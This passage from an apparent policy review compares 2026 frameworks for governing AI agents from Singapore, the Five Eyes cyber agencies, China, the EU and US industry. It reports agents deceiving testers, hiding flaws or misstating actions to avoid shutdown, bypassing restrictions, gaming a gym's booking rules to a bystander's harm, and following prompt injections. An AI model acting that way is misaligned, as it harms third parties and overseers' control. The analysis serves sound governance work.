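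The framework's controls for groups of agents are structured messages instead of free text and limits on shared memory. These could reduce misunderstandings between agents within a company, but they would do little to prevent collusion between pricing agents, which can follow each other's prices without exchanging messages.

Agents from outside suppliers pose a different problem, because a deployer may not know what they infer from conversations or how they store data. The pharmaceutical company MSD therefore restricts agents bundled with purchased software to that software by default. This limits the damage an agent can do elsewhere, though MSD still relies on the supplier for what happens inside the product.

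Version 1.5 weakens very little of version 1.0. Under the closest form of supervision, a person now only reviews and approves an agent's actions, and no longer directs them. The advice to give employees "regular refreshers" no longer includes the word "regular". Version 1.5 also holds organisations accountable for agents' "actions" instead of their "behaviours and actions", but this looks like editing, because both versions use "decisions and actions" elsewhere. None of these changes removes a safeguard, and the additions are far more substantial.

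The framework does not attribute particular changes to particular companies, so it isn't clear what the companies asked for or which requests IMDA turned down. The law firm Rajah & Tann says in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* that it contributed some of the additions. The acknowledgements list banks, cloud providers, consultancies, security companies and eight government agencies, including the consumer regulator, but no obvious trade union or consumer association.

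### GovTech's framework: from capabilities to controls

For a fuller list of controls, IMDA refers readers to the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework from GovTech, the agency that develops Singapore's digital public services. GovTech's Responsible AI team created the framework with feedback from the digital ministry and the Cyber Security Agency, according to the project's website, *Agentic Risk Capability Framework*.

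In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) organise the framework around capabilities, which are the actions a system can carry out by itself, such as running code or making payments. They prefer to base rules on capabilities rather than tools because many search tools do the same job and a single tool may do many jobs. The framework has 13 capabilities and also covers the parts of each agent and the design of the whole system.

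Each risk in the framework's register combines one of these elements with a type of failure and a resulting hazard. The failure may be that the agent performs badly, an attacker manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. For example, internet access lets an attacker manipulate an agent through a malicious website, which could lead to stolen data or harmful content, among other hazards. To control this risk, the register recommends using filters to detect attacks, cleaning web content before it enters the prompt, and using search services that return structured results.

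A company next scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets a minimum score for each. Khoo and colleagues work through two imaginary systems:

| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Writes reports from web searches | Builds web apps for people without technical skills |
| Risks that apply | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum scores | Impact 3, likelihood 4 | Impact 3, likelihood 3 |
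| Example | Prompt injection from a website: impact 4, likelihood 5 | Deleting a database: impact 3, likelihood 4 |
| Risks that need controls | 10 | 25 |

The Vibe Coder has twice as many risks from its capabilities as the Researcher, which implies that it has 20 and the Researcher has 10, with the other 28 risks common to both systems. The Vibe Coder also has 25 risks that need controls, compared with the Researcher's 10, but this difference is harder to interpret because the Vibe Coder's company also chose a lower minimum for likelihood.

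The method could miss rare disasters, because a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would fall below the minimum in both examples. Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support. This makes the register easier to manage, but it would have excluded many of the harms that Chan and colleagues anticipated in 2023. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that some risks come from combining capabilities and may remain after a company has applied the controls. For instance, an agent that can read confidential files and search the web might put some of their contents into a search query.

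GovTech Singapore argues that earlier work, including OpenAI's practices and Google's security principles, is either too narrow or too general for organisations to apply. Its *Comparison to other frameworks* compares GovTech's framework with six others. GovTech rates its own coverage of agents as strong, but gives the same rating to Google's security framework and to guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation. It places its framework between the general NIST framework, which leaves most choices to the organisation, and the EU's AI Act, which imposes strict legal duties.

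GovTech recommends combining frameworks, for example by using OWASP's guidance to analyse attacks and its own to select controls. It acknowledges that its own framework "lacks formal empirical evaluation" and finds little or no such evaluation of the other six. Companies therefore cannot yet choose a framework based on evidence of which one prevents the most harm.

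## Other governments: cyber security agencies, China and the European Union

Singapore's framework advises organisations that want to use agents. Cyber security agencies in five other countries, whose job is to protect networks, advise caution. Three Chinese authorities have to both control agents and spread their use through the economy. The EU relies mainly on a general AI law that the European Commission proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

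### Six agencies that protect networks

Six agencies issued the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026: the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. All except CISA are signals intelligence agencies or belong to one. The guidance is for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, because agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

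The agencies name four traits that set agents apart from ordinary language models. Agents pursue underspecified objectives, act autonomously, behave in a goal-directed way and make long-term plans. Three of these match Chan and colleagues' properties of agency almost word for word, and the other is close to directness of impact. But Chan and colleagues went on from there to systemic harm and the concentration of power, while the agencies went on to stolen credentials and careless permissions. They sort the risks into five categories:

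- **Privilege risks:** an agent has more access than it needs. In the agencies' scenario, a procurement agent can reach financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.
- **Design and configuration risks:** somebody set the system up badly. A customer support agent checks permissions only when it starts, so an attacker who later takes over one of its components can go on using the old permissions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
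- **Behaviour risks:** the agent does something its makers did not intend, or an attacker manipulates it. An agent whose goal is to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structural risks:** connected agents and tools fail together. A small flaw makes agents hand tasks back and forth until they strain the system, and some agents then accept other agents' invented results as true.
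- **Accountability risks:** nobody can work out why something happened. Several agents each play a limited part in approving a payment, the result is wrong, and fragmented logs hide which of them caused the error.

An attacker drives the main scenario in each of the first three categories, as might be expected from agencies that defend networks. Even under behaviour risks, the main scenario has a malicious insider asking an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". But the agencies go further than Singapore on one subject that doesn't depend on attackers, warning that agents may behave differently during a test, conceal vulnerabilities they discover, or misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown.

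The agencies are stricter than Singapore about which tasks to start with. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Suitable tasks are repetitive and well defined. Even for these, the agencies suggest that organisations first ask whether they could reduce or drop the task, which may be safer than automating it. Organisations that go ahead should give agents little access and autonomy at first, extend both as evaluations allow, and prioritise reversibility over efficiency.

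The agencies don't list suitable tasks, and an everyday task isn't necessarily low-risk. Two of their examples of excessive access are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The low-risk rule is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, which includes controls for agents that reset systems or delete critical records. Presumably the agencies expect some readers to use agents for such work anyway.

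The agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and add approval by a person when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents looks weak as a control, because agents that run on the same model may share its flaws, and three approvals may be little better than one. The agencies also don't discuss approval fatigue, although they observe that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. They do insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

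The guidance mainly covers harm to the organisation that runs the agent, and to the country if that organisation runs a power grid. It mentions customers mostly as people whose data might leak. It does not cover lost jobs, collusion between pricing agents, or assistants that manipulate their users. It also includes no remedy for a person harmed by an agent, because "accountability" in this document mostly means tracing a failure and assigning responsibility for it inside the organisation. The guidance has no legal force. The agencies say it is not legal advice, and they accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

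### What changed in August

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions that nobody had authorised. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that formal guidance will replace this interim advice. The advice has a different starting point from the joint guidance. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it is mainly for organisations that give their agents a lot of autonomy, and it asks them to decide first how much each agent needs.

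The NCSC says every agent should run in a sandbox. It ranks network restrictions on a four-level scale, from letting the agent connect to anything to allowing no outside connection and running the model locally. Because an agent may find flaws in the sandbox, the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation. It also warns against relying on instructions alone, because the software compresses the agent's earlier context on long tasks and may drop an important restriction. To stop an agent, the operator may have to cut its network access and its connection to the model as well as end its program.

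The NCSC's advice also does more for outsiders than the joint guidance, in which an agent's identity mostly helps the organisation that owns it. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for third parties to attribute, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can look up. A company that found an unfamiliar agent in its systems would then know whom to contact.

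Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes press reports of an Australian case from the same month, in which an assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The joint guidance already covered this behaviour, which it calls specification gaming, but its scenarios were about damage to the organisation running the agent. In this case, the agent served its user well enough but harmed an identifiable third party.

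The Australian Signals Directorate responded by extending its advice to individuals, saying that they too should keep agents to low-risk tasks and should review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where these might affect other people. It also told businesses with online services that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in those services quickly and at scale. This places some of the burden on the third party, as OpenAI's white paper did with the airline. It is reasonable to ask a gym's software supplier to fix its booking system, but the customer on the waiting list had no way to prevent the harm.

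A day earlier, another part of the Australian government had released *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the industry department about agents that operate across organisational boundaries. Even within one government, the choice of risks can depend on which department a report is written for.

### China: a plan to control agents and promote them

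On 8 May 2026, a week after the joint guidance, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two economic ministries issued their Implementation Opinions on agents. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* has 38 items, half of which are uses the authorities want to promote. A summary by Xinhua, the state news agency, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), links the document to the national "AI plus" programme, which aims to bring AI into the whole economy.

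The Opinions define agents as intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. The definition covers robots as well as software, and the authorities hope to see "embodied agents" used in cleaning, elderly care and disaster rescue.

#### The registration platform

The most distinctive proposal is to explore registration platforms for agents. A platform would manage each agent's digital identity, help others find the agent and hold a declaration of what it can do. It would also let others check who developed the agent, how it is deployed, which protocols it uses and whether it has certificates of compliance. For instance, a shop could look up an unfamiliar shopping agent before accepting its order.

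Singapore and the six cyber agencies also recommend registers, but each of theirs would list a single organisation's agents. The Chinese platforms would cover agents with different owners, as part of a planned "intelligent internet" with its own systems for identity, payments and resolving conflicts. That could reduce the lack of trust between agents that Hammond and colleagues described.

The authorities don't explain who would run the platforms, whether registration would be compulsory or who could see the records. These details matter because an identity that lets a shop check an agent could also let officials follow the agent's user from one service to the next. OpenAI's white paper said identifiers should stay optional in many settings for this reason.

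#### The risks

Some of the risks also appear in the joint guidance, including poisoned data, privacy leaks, supply chain weaknesses and loss of operational control. The authorities also want to prevent criminals from using agents for fraud, automated attacks and false information. Other concerns, which the cyber agencies do not mention, are closer to those of Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The authorities say agents should not exploit people through data or humanlike behaviour, and they single out addiction and emotional dependence among children and the elderly.

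The Opinions would also divide decisions into those only the user may take, those an agent may take with the user's authorisation, and those it may take alone. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and have the final say over them. The final say protects users much less when an action is irreversible, like the purchase of the ticket to Japan, so their protection depends on which decisions an agent may take alone, and the authorities have not yet settled this.

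TC260, China's national committee for cyber security standards, gives more detail in a 90-page research report. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report identifies 11 security threats across four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and action. Google DeepMind's researchers sorted their traps for agents in a similar way. The TC260 report is mostly about near-term problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures. It also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system, which suggests some concern about losing control.

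Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider catastrophic scenarios overstated, because people can always limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or switch it off. This argument depends on these controls working, and the NCSC's warning that agents may find flaws in their own sandboxes is a reason to doubt that they will. Views in Beijing may be shifting. By September, a newsletter by Wagner and Lindblad was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk.

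#### Control and promotion together

The authorities combine the two aims by regulating agents according to their use. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide where agents may operate and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday uses such as entertainment and office work, the authorities rely on companies' own assessments, reporting, the rules of online platforms and industry self-regulation.

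The list of 19 uses includes credit approval, medical diagnosis, power dispatch and the review of evidence in court. These tasks are not low-risk, so the Chinese authorities are encouraging agents in areas where the six cyber agencies would keep them out, at least for now. They also want adoption to happen quickly. In 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set a target of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 for agents and other new AI applications. *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a note from the University of Hong Kong, calls this a typical top-down approach and contrasts it with Singapore's bottom-up one.

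China's promotion of agents is also partly nationalist. The Opinions favour compatibility with open-source chips and operating systems and call on Chinese companies to help write international standards. About two weeks before their release, the government blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus. According to PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the decision suggests that Beijing considers agents strategically sensitive.

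The Opinions mainly address harm to users, especially children and the elderly, and to the public as a whole. But the state decides much of what counts as harm to the public, since agents must conform to "mainstream societal values". The Opinions also promote using agents to guide public opinion, which Gabriel and colleagues might well have listed as a danger. They recommend agents for job training and for disputes over unpaid wages, but they don't discuss the jobs that agents might replace.

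The Opinions are a policy plan with no penalties or effective date of its own, and many items only commit the authorities to "explore" or "study" an issue. Companies in China would still be unwise to ignore the plan, because the same authorities write and enforce binding rules. More specific documents soon followed. On 1 July TC260 released a practice guideline on deploying and using agents. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* links it to existing laws on cyber security, data and personal information. The committee also drafted a guide to security when agents interact, and the consultation closed on 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*.

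### The EU: a binding law that was not written for agents

The EU's AI Act applies to machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. That includes agents, although the Act has no special category for them. It distinguishes the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. A software firm that builds a customer service agent is therefore a provider, even if another company trained the model, and a bank that uses the agent is a deployer. People who use an agent privately have no duties as deployers.

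Four sets of rules matter most for agents:

| Rule | Example for an agent | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | A shopping assistant must not exploit a user's age or disability in a way that causes significant harm | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | The developer must document the model behind the agent | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
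| Transparency | People must know that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight | A person must be able to stop an agent that screens job applicants | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The **transparency** rule is the simplest. If an agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the company that built the agent must make sure the person who answers learns that the caller is a machine, unless this is obvious. If the agent books through the restaurant's website instead, it might not deal with a person at all, and the rule then doesn't help diners who can't get a table because agents have booked them all.

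The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, such as AI for choosing job applicants, assessing people's credit or deciding who receives public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people supervising them can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The Act also mentions the danger of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every step.

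General-purpose agents are hard to classify under the EU AI Act because a system's risk category depends largely on its intended purpose, and these agents have no single purpose. The Act deals with this partly by shifting responsibility. A company that uses a general office agent to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties this involves. Many small firms would probably not realise this had happened. A shopping agent usually stays outside the high-risk category even if it wastes a lot of money, so the ticket to Japan would not trigger these duties.

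The rules on **general-purpose models** apply to the developer whatever the agent's task. Every developer must give technical information to companies that build on its model, with some exceptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can add other models to this category based on criteria that include their autonomy and the tools they can use. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions tool use, interference with critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves, so its drafters anticipated some of the dangers of agents.

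#### What the EU has postponed, and what it can enforce

The EU AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until December 2027, the Act's human oversight duties don't bind a company whose agent rejects job applicants, though discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

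Enforcement against model developers began on 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) reports that the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce most of the rules on finished AI systems.

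The Commission can now act against the company that trained an agent's model, while the most detailed duties for companies that build and use agents in sensitive work are more than a year away. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is therefore debatable whether the exemption covers the 2026 break-ins, in which models under test got into other companies' systems.

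The AI Act covers the widest range of people, because it protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of anyone an AI system affects. It protects a rejected job applicant who never chose to deal with an agent as much as it protects the employer. People can complain to an authority if they think somebody has broken the rules. But the Act doesn't give them a right to compensation, and it offers little protection against small or purely financial harms, such as an unwanted purchase.

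#### Agents and personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to organisations that use agents to process personal data. It requires them to collect the data for specified purposes and use no more of it than they need. Both requirements are harder to meet when an agent chooses its own steps. For example, the agent in Singapore put unnecessary personal details into applications for social assistance. An agent with a long-term memory may also use details from one task in an unrelated one.

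On 20 July 2026, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, and the country's AI and Digital Council published a note on AI agents. According to *Agentic AI*, from the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, the note considers where the GDPR might come under strain and which legal and technical measures could help. Such a note concerns everyone whose data an agent handles, whether or not they use the agent. For example, a user's assistant may read emails from dozens of people who never agreed to deal with it.

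The note has no legal force. Inside Global Tech describes it as exploratory, with no definitive expectations and no announcement of further guidance. The GDPR remains binding, and the most serious breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies therefore have to work out how the GDPR's requirement to collect personal data for specified purposes applies to software that decides its next step as it runs.

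## What developers told the US government about agent security

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public how to secure AI agents. Everyone was asked the same questions, so the risks they chose to discuss are easier to compare than those in the frameworks from OpenAI, Google and Singapore, which were written for different purposes. The comparison is still imperfect because respondents could choose which questions to answer.

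### What CAISI asked, and what it left out

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) has five groups of questions. They cover threats to agents, practices that counter them, ways to assess an agent's security, ways to limit and monitor the places where agents act, and what government and researchers should do next. CAISI was mainly interested in three kinds of risk that come from having an AI model inside the software:

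- **Attacks through data:** somebody poisons the model's training data or uses prompt injection on a running agent.
- **Backdoors:** somebody deliberately builds a hidden weakness into the model.
- **Harm from uncompromised models:** nobody has tampered with the model, but it pursues the wrong goal or follows its instructions in a harmful way.

CAISI did not want comments on the security of generative AI in general, on chatbots that don't act autonomously, or on the use of agents for cyberattacks. It also limited its questions to security, so none is about lost jobs, emotional dependence or compensation for victims. One question does cover third parties who deal with an agent without using it.

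More than 930 organisations and individuals replied, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review for the Technology Policy Institute, puts the number of substantive replies at just over 80. CAISI's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. The agreement about adoption is less informative than it seems, because CAISI had asked how far security threats were a barrier to adoption.

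### Two replies compared

Anthropic and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and sells agents, both filed detailed replies in March. They began with different risks:

| | Anthropic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| First risk | An agent does harm within its permissions, though nobody has attacked it | Agents cannot reliably separate instructions from data, which attackers exploit |
| Main controls | Safeguards at four layers: the model, its tools, the software that runs it and its environment | Input filters, model training, sandboxes and fixed rules outside the model |
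| Who must act | Developers, deployers and toolmakers, with government helping to measure security | Mainly the builders of agents, with guidance from NIST |
| Binding rules | Opposes mandated designs, but accepts that some regulations might include measurement | Requests none |
| Own products mentioned | Plan Mode, Claude Cowork, a directory of reviewed connectors | Perplexity Computer |

#### Anthropic: harm without an attacker

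Anthropic (2026) gives three examples of its first risk. In one, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes both sets. Another agent has no access to email, so it passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. A third is barred from the personnel system but works out people's salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read.

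NIST's guidance defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". Anthropic argues that its examples don't fit this definition, because the agents had permission for everything they did. It therefore wants NIST to develop terms for such failures. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft also told NIST that the existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

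This gap matters because companies can't count or compare incidents that have no agreed definition. Anthropic's description of these as failures in which "nothing malfunctioned" is harder to accept. The agent that used the calendar got around a restriction, like the agent in OpenAI's white paper that cannot buy a ticket but emails somebody who can. An employer whose salary data had leaked would probably blame the model or the permissions. Agreeing that nothing had malfunctioned would make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

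Anthropic's four layers help in working out how much damage a failure can do. A model that is compromised by a prompt injection inside a tightly restricted sandbox does much less harm than one with broad access to files and passwords. Most security testing covers only the model, so a deployer may know how often attacks succeed but not what a successful attack can do. The approach also leaves much of the security work to deployers, since they often control the other three layers.

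Anthropic was less convincing about how urgent the problem was. In March, it described the threats as largely theoretical and said its list came from research rather than observed incidents, but researchers had already found hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw.

#### Perplexity: rules that the model cannot override

*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a lightly adapted version of Perplexity's reply to the US government. Two of its four authors are also affiliated with Purdue University. The paper cites documented attacks on OpenClaw and describes prompt injection as one of the most significant emerging threats. For example, a web page could contain instructions for a browsing agent to send the user's calendar entries to an attacker.

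Filters can catch many such attacks, but false alarms are a problem when attacks are rare. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, then at the rates OpenAI measured for Operator's monitor, a million screens would produce about 99 correct alarms and 3,360 false ones, so about 97 percent of the alarms would be false. Pausing the agent at every alarm would make it much less useful.

Li and colleagues therefore want at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model, similar to the policy engine in Google's security paper. This layer might allow only approved tools or limit how often an agent can transfer money. Such rules are predictable, but someone has to write them, and detailed permissions are hard to maintain when an agent's tasks keep changing.

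Groups of agents need further rules because an agent with few permissions may persuade a more privileged one to do something that neither the first agent nor its user could do alone. Perplexity asks NIST for guidance on how agents should delegate work and pass on permissions. Anthropic also considers the problem unsolved, but warns against prescribing particular designs while companies are still experimenting.

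Neither company proposes much for people outside the system. Anthropic's answer on the parties an agent deals with mostly covers outside tools. Elsewhere it says agents should identify themselves to website owners, who could then decide how to treat them. But it objects to intermediaries that block agents or charge them by default, and its own agents would benefit if NIST agreed. Perplexity did not answer the question about third parties.

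### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the other replies

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Amazon and Microsoft both want NIST to add material on agents to its existing frameworks instead of creating a separate one. Amazon uses the image of a "security box" to argue that limits make it possible to use agents. Google calls for benchmarks designed for agents. All three positions are compatible with voluntary guidance.

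In other replies, the recommended control more clearly matches the company's business. Okta, which sells identity management, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposes a naming service for agents based on domain names. Anthropic recommends that trusted parties vet the tools agents use, and it maintains a directory of vetted tools. These companies may well be right, since people often sell what they believe in, but NIST's choice could give one company's design a lasting advantage. Wallsten and Oh Lam think the variety of companies involved makes it hard for any one to dominate the process.

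The lack of calls for binding rules is weak evidence of what companies would accept, because NIST is not a regulator and had asked for help with voluntary guidelines. Still, some respondents explicitly argued against mandates. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, warned that premature rules could "freeze security approaches in place", Cybersecurity Dive reports. Voluntary guidance could also become hard to avoid. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a NIST standard as a benchmark for negligence, and expect government buyers and insurers to adopt it.

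Researchers at Princeton University were more concerned with reliability in their *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). According to Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary, they argue that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 percent, or between one failure in 1,000 attempts and one in 100,000, which today's agents do not provide. Anthropic also wants better measurement, but it doesn't say how reliable an agent should be before it runs a power grid. A numerical target would give deployers a reason to refuse an agent that missed it, even one with good defences against attackers.

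The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, raises broader concerns than Perplexity in its reply, referring to research on models that resist shutdown. Like Perplexity, it appeals to CAISI's interest in adoption, arguing that solving these problems would make people and businesses more willing to adopt agents.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic and Perplexity both doubt that people can supervise agents one action at a time. Anthropic warns of "consent fatigue", or approval fatigue, when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

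Li and colleagues suggest letting users set a risk threshold, so the agent asks for approval only when an action exceeds it. ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta also want human oversight to depend on the stakes, and Singapore already recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. This could save people a lot of time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions are irreversible. If only those needed approval, an agent that took 500 actions would ask about four times.

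Deciding which actions are risky is difficult. A hijacked agent could rate a harmful action as safe, so the agent shouldn't be the only judge of its own risk. Actions that each look safe can also do harm in combination. Perplexity also suggests that agents use past approvals to learn when they need to ask. But a tired user who approves nearly everything would teach the agent to stop asking.

### How people supervise agents in practice

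Anthropic's February study used two sources. Records from Claude Code covered whole sessions, but only from one product, which people mostly use for programming. A random sample of 998,481 individual actions from Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build on its models, covered a much wider range of agents. Claude classified the actions by complexity and human involvement because privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the data directly.

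| What Anthropic measured | New users or simple tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |
| Actions on the public interface with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

The first two rows compare users by experience, and the third compares tasks by complexity. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

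Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise agents differently, but not necessarily less. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, but the interruptions are limited evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because it was slow or doing too much (17 percent). The study doesn't show how often users caught a dangerous action, or whether those who approved everything automatically suffered more harm.

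The comparison between new and experienced users has other weaknesses. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may have taken time to find the setting that turns this off. The most experienced group had completed about 750 sessions in accounts at most five months old, or about five a day, and people who use an agent that often may have trusted it more from the start. Programmers can also test an agent's work before releasing it, which is harder for someone whose agent gives medical or legal advice.

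On the public interface, human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, and the study has no data on whether interruptions there made up for the decline. The true levels may be even lower, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. In Claude Code, Anthropic reports that Claude asked questions in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate on the simplest. Such questions help when the agent is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong or following an attacker's instructions.

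In February Anthropic argued that requiring approval for every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its data support the narrower claim that such a rule would conflict with how many experienced programmers work. They are not evidence against requiring approval for a few serious actions. The March reply also stated, with more certainty than the study, that "Oversight has not decreased, it has moved."

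### From the March reply to the April principles

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post from April 2026, is for a more general audience. It restates five principles from August 2025: keep humans in control, align agents with human values, secure their interactions, be transparent and protect privacy. It also repeats the four layers from the March reply and the request for shared benchmarks, evidence and open standards. It leaves out the arguments against mandates and the complaints about intermediaries, which were aimed at policymakers.

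In applying the principle of "aligning with human values", the post narrows it to alignment with what the user expects, and discusses when an agent should ask its user for clarification. This narrower meaning leaves out harm to other people, as Google's security paper also does.

The post also describes Plan Mode more favourably. This Claude Code feature lets users review and approve a plan before the agent starts. In March, Anthropic had said that approving a plan did not replace approving individual actions, which remained an important control. In April, it presented Plan Mode as an alternative to repeated approval requests, while noting that users could still intervene during the work. It said users tend to care most about the overall strategy, but this is a claim about their preferences rather than about safety.

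Users get fewer permission requests if they approve a plan, but a prompt injection may arrive afterward. The plan then protects them only if something keeps the agent to it. Perplexity's reply describes a design called CaMeL that does this with two models. One sees only the user's request and writes the plan, while the other reads emails and web pages but cannot change the sequence of steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an agent to a plan is difficult for open-ended tasks, because nobody can specify every legitimate sequence in advance.

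## Where the frameworks agree

Companies that answered the US government's questions recommended many of the same controls, but they were all answering one agency. The 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing the risks of agents is broader, covering laws, guidance and products from several countries. Academics, developers and officials worked on it together and identified ten principles with support from both governments and developers.

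### How the authors arrived at ten principles

The Consensus came out of a meeting in Singapore from 17 to 19 May 2026, which IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* describes as a gathering of leading AI experts. The companion report starts with hazards from the Chinese committee TC260's research report, the joint guidance from the six cyber agencies, a list of top risks from the software security organisation OWASP, and academic papers. It matches each hazard to a principle, then uses laws and official guidance to identify what governments ask for, and company documents and research to identify what developers do. Participants and other experts commented on several drafts before publication in July.

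The authors call their findings exploratory. They left out most risks that agents inherit from the underlying models, and they do not claim that their list of hazards is complete. They also say that agreement on agents is thinner than on more established AI risks. They did not grade the principles one by one, but their comments give a rough idea of how mature each practice is:

| Principle | Hazard | Main controls | Maturity |
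|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent gains or uses more power than its task needs | Permissions for each task, isolated environments | Widely agreed and built into products |
| Traceable identity | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or for whom | Unique identifiers, records of delegation | Becoming standard on cloud platforms, but hard for short-lived agents |
| Auditability | Investigators have no record of what an agent did | Tamper-evident logs | Regulators share a baseline, and tools exist |
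| Validated deployment | An organisation releases an agent without knowing its limits | Tests of the whole agent, gradual release | Few established methods |
| Adversarial resilience | Attackers exploit an agent's tools, suppliers or contact with other agents | Simulated attacks, supplier checks | Developing, as new attacks can defeat tested defences |
| Multi-agent stability | Errors and feedback loops spread between agents | Models of how faults spread, system-wide limits | Among the newest, with many open problems |
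| Runtime assurance | An agent drifts away from the behaviour its deployer approved | Independent monitoring, memory checks | Emerging |
| Interruptibility | Nobody can stop or reverse a harmful action | Shutdown switches outside the agent's control, rollback | Broad agreement on stopping agents; ways to undo their actions are newer |
| Legibility | People cannot understand why an agent acted | Readable plans and explanations | An old requirement, but written reasoning may be unfaithful |
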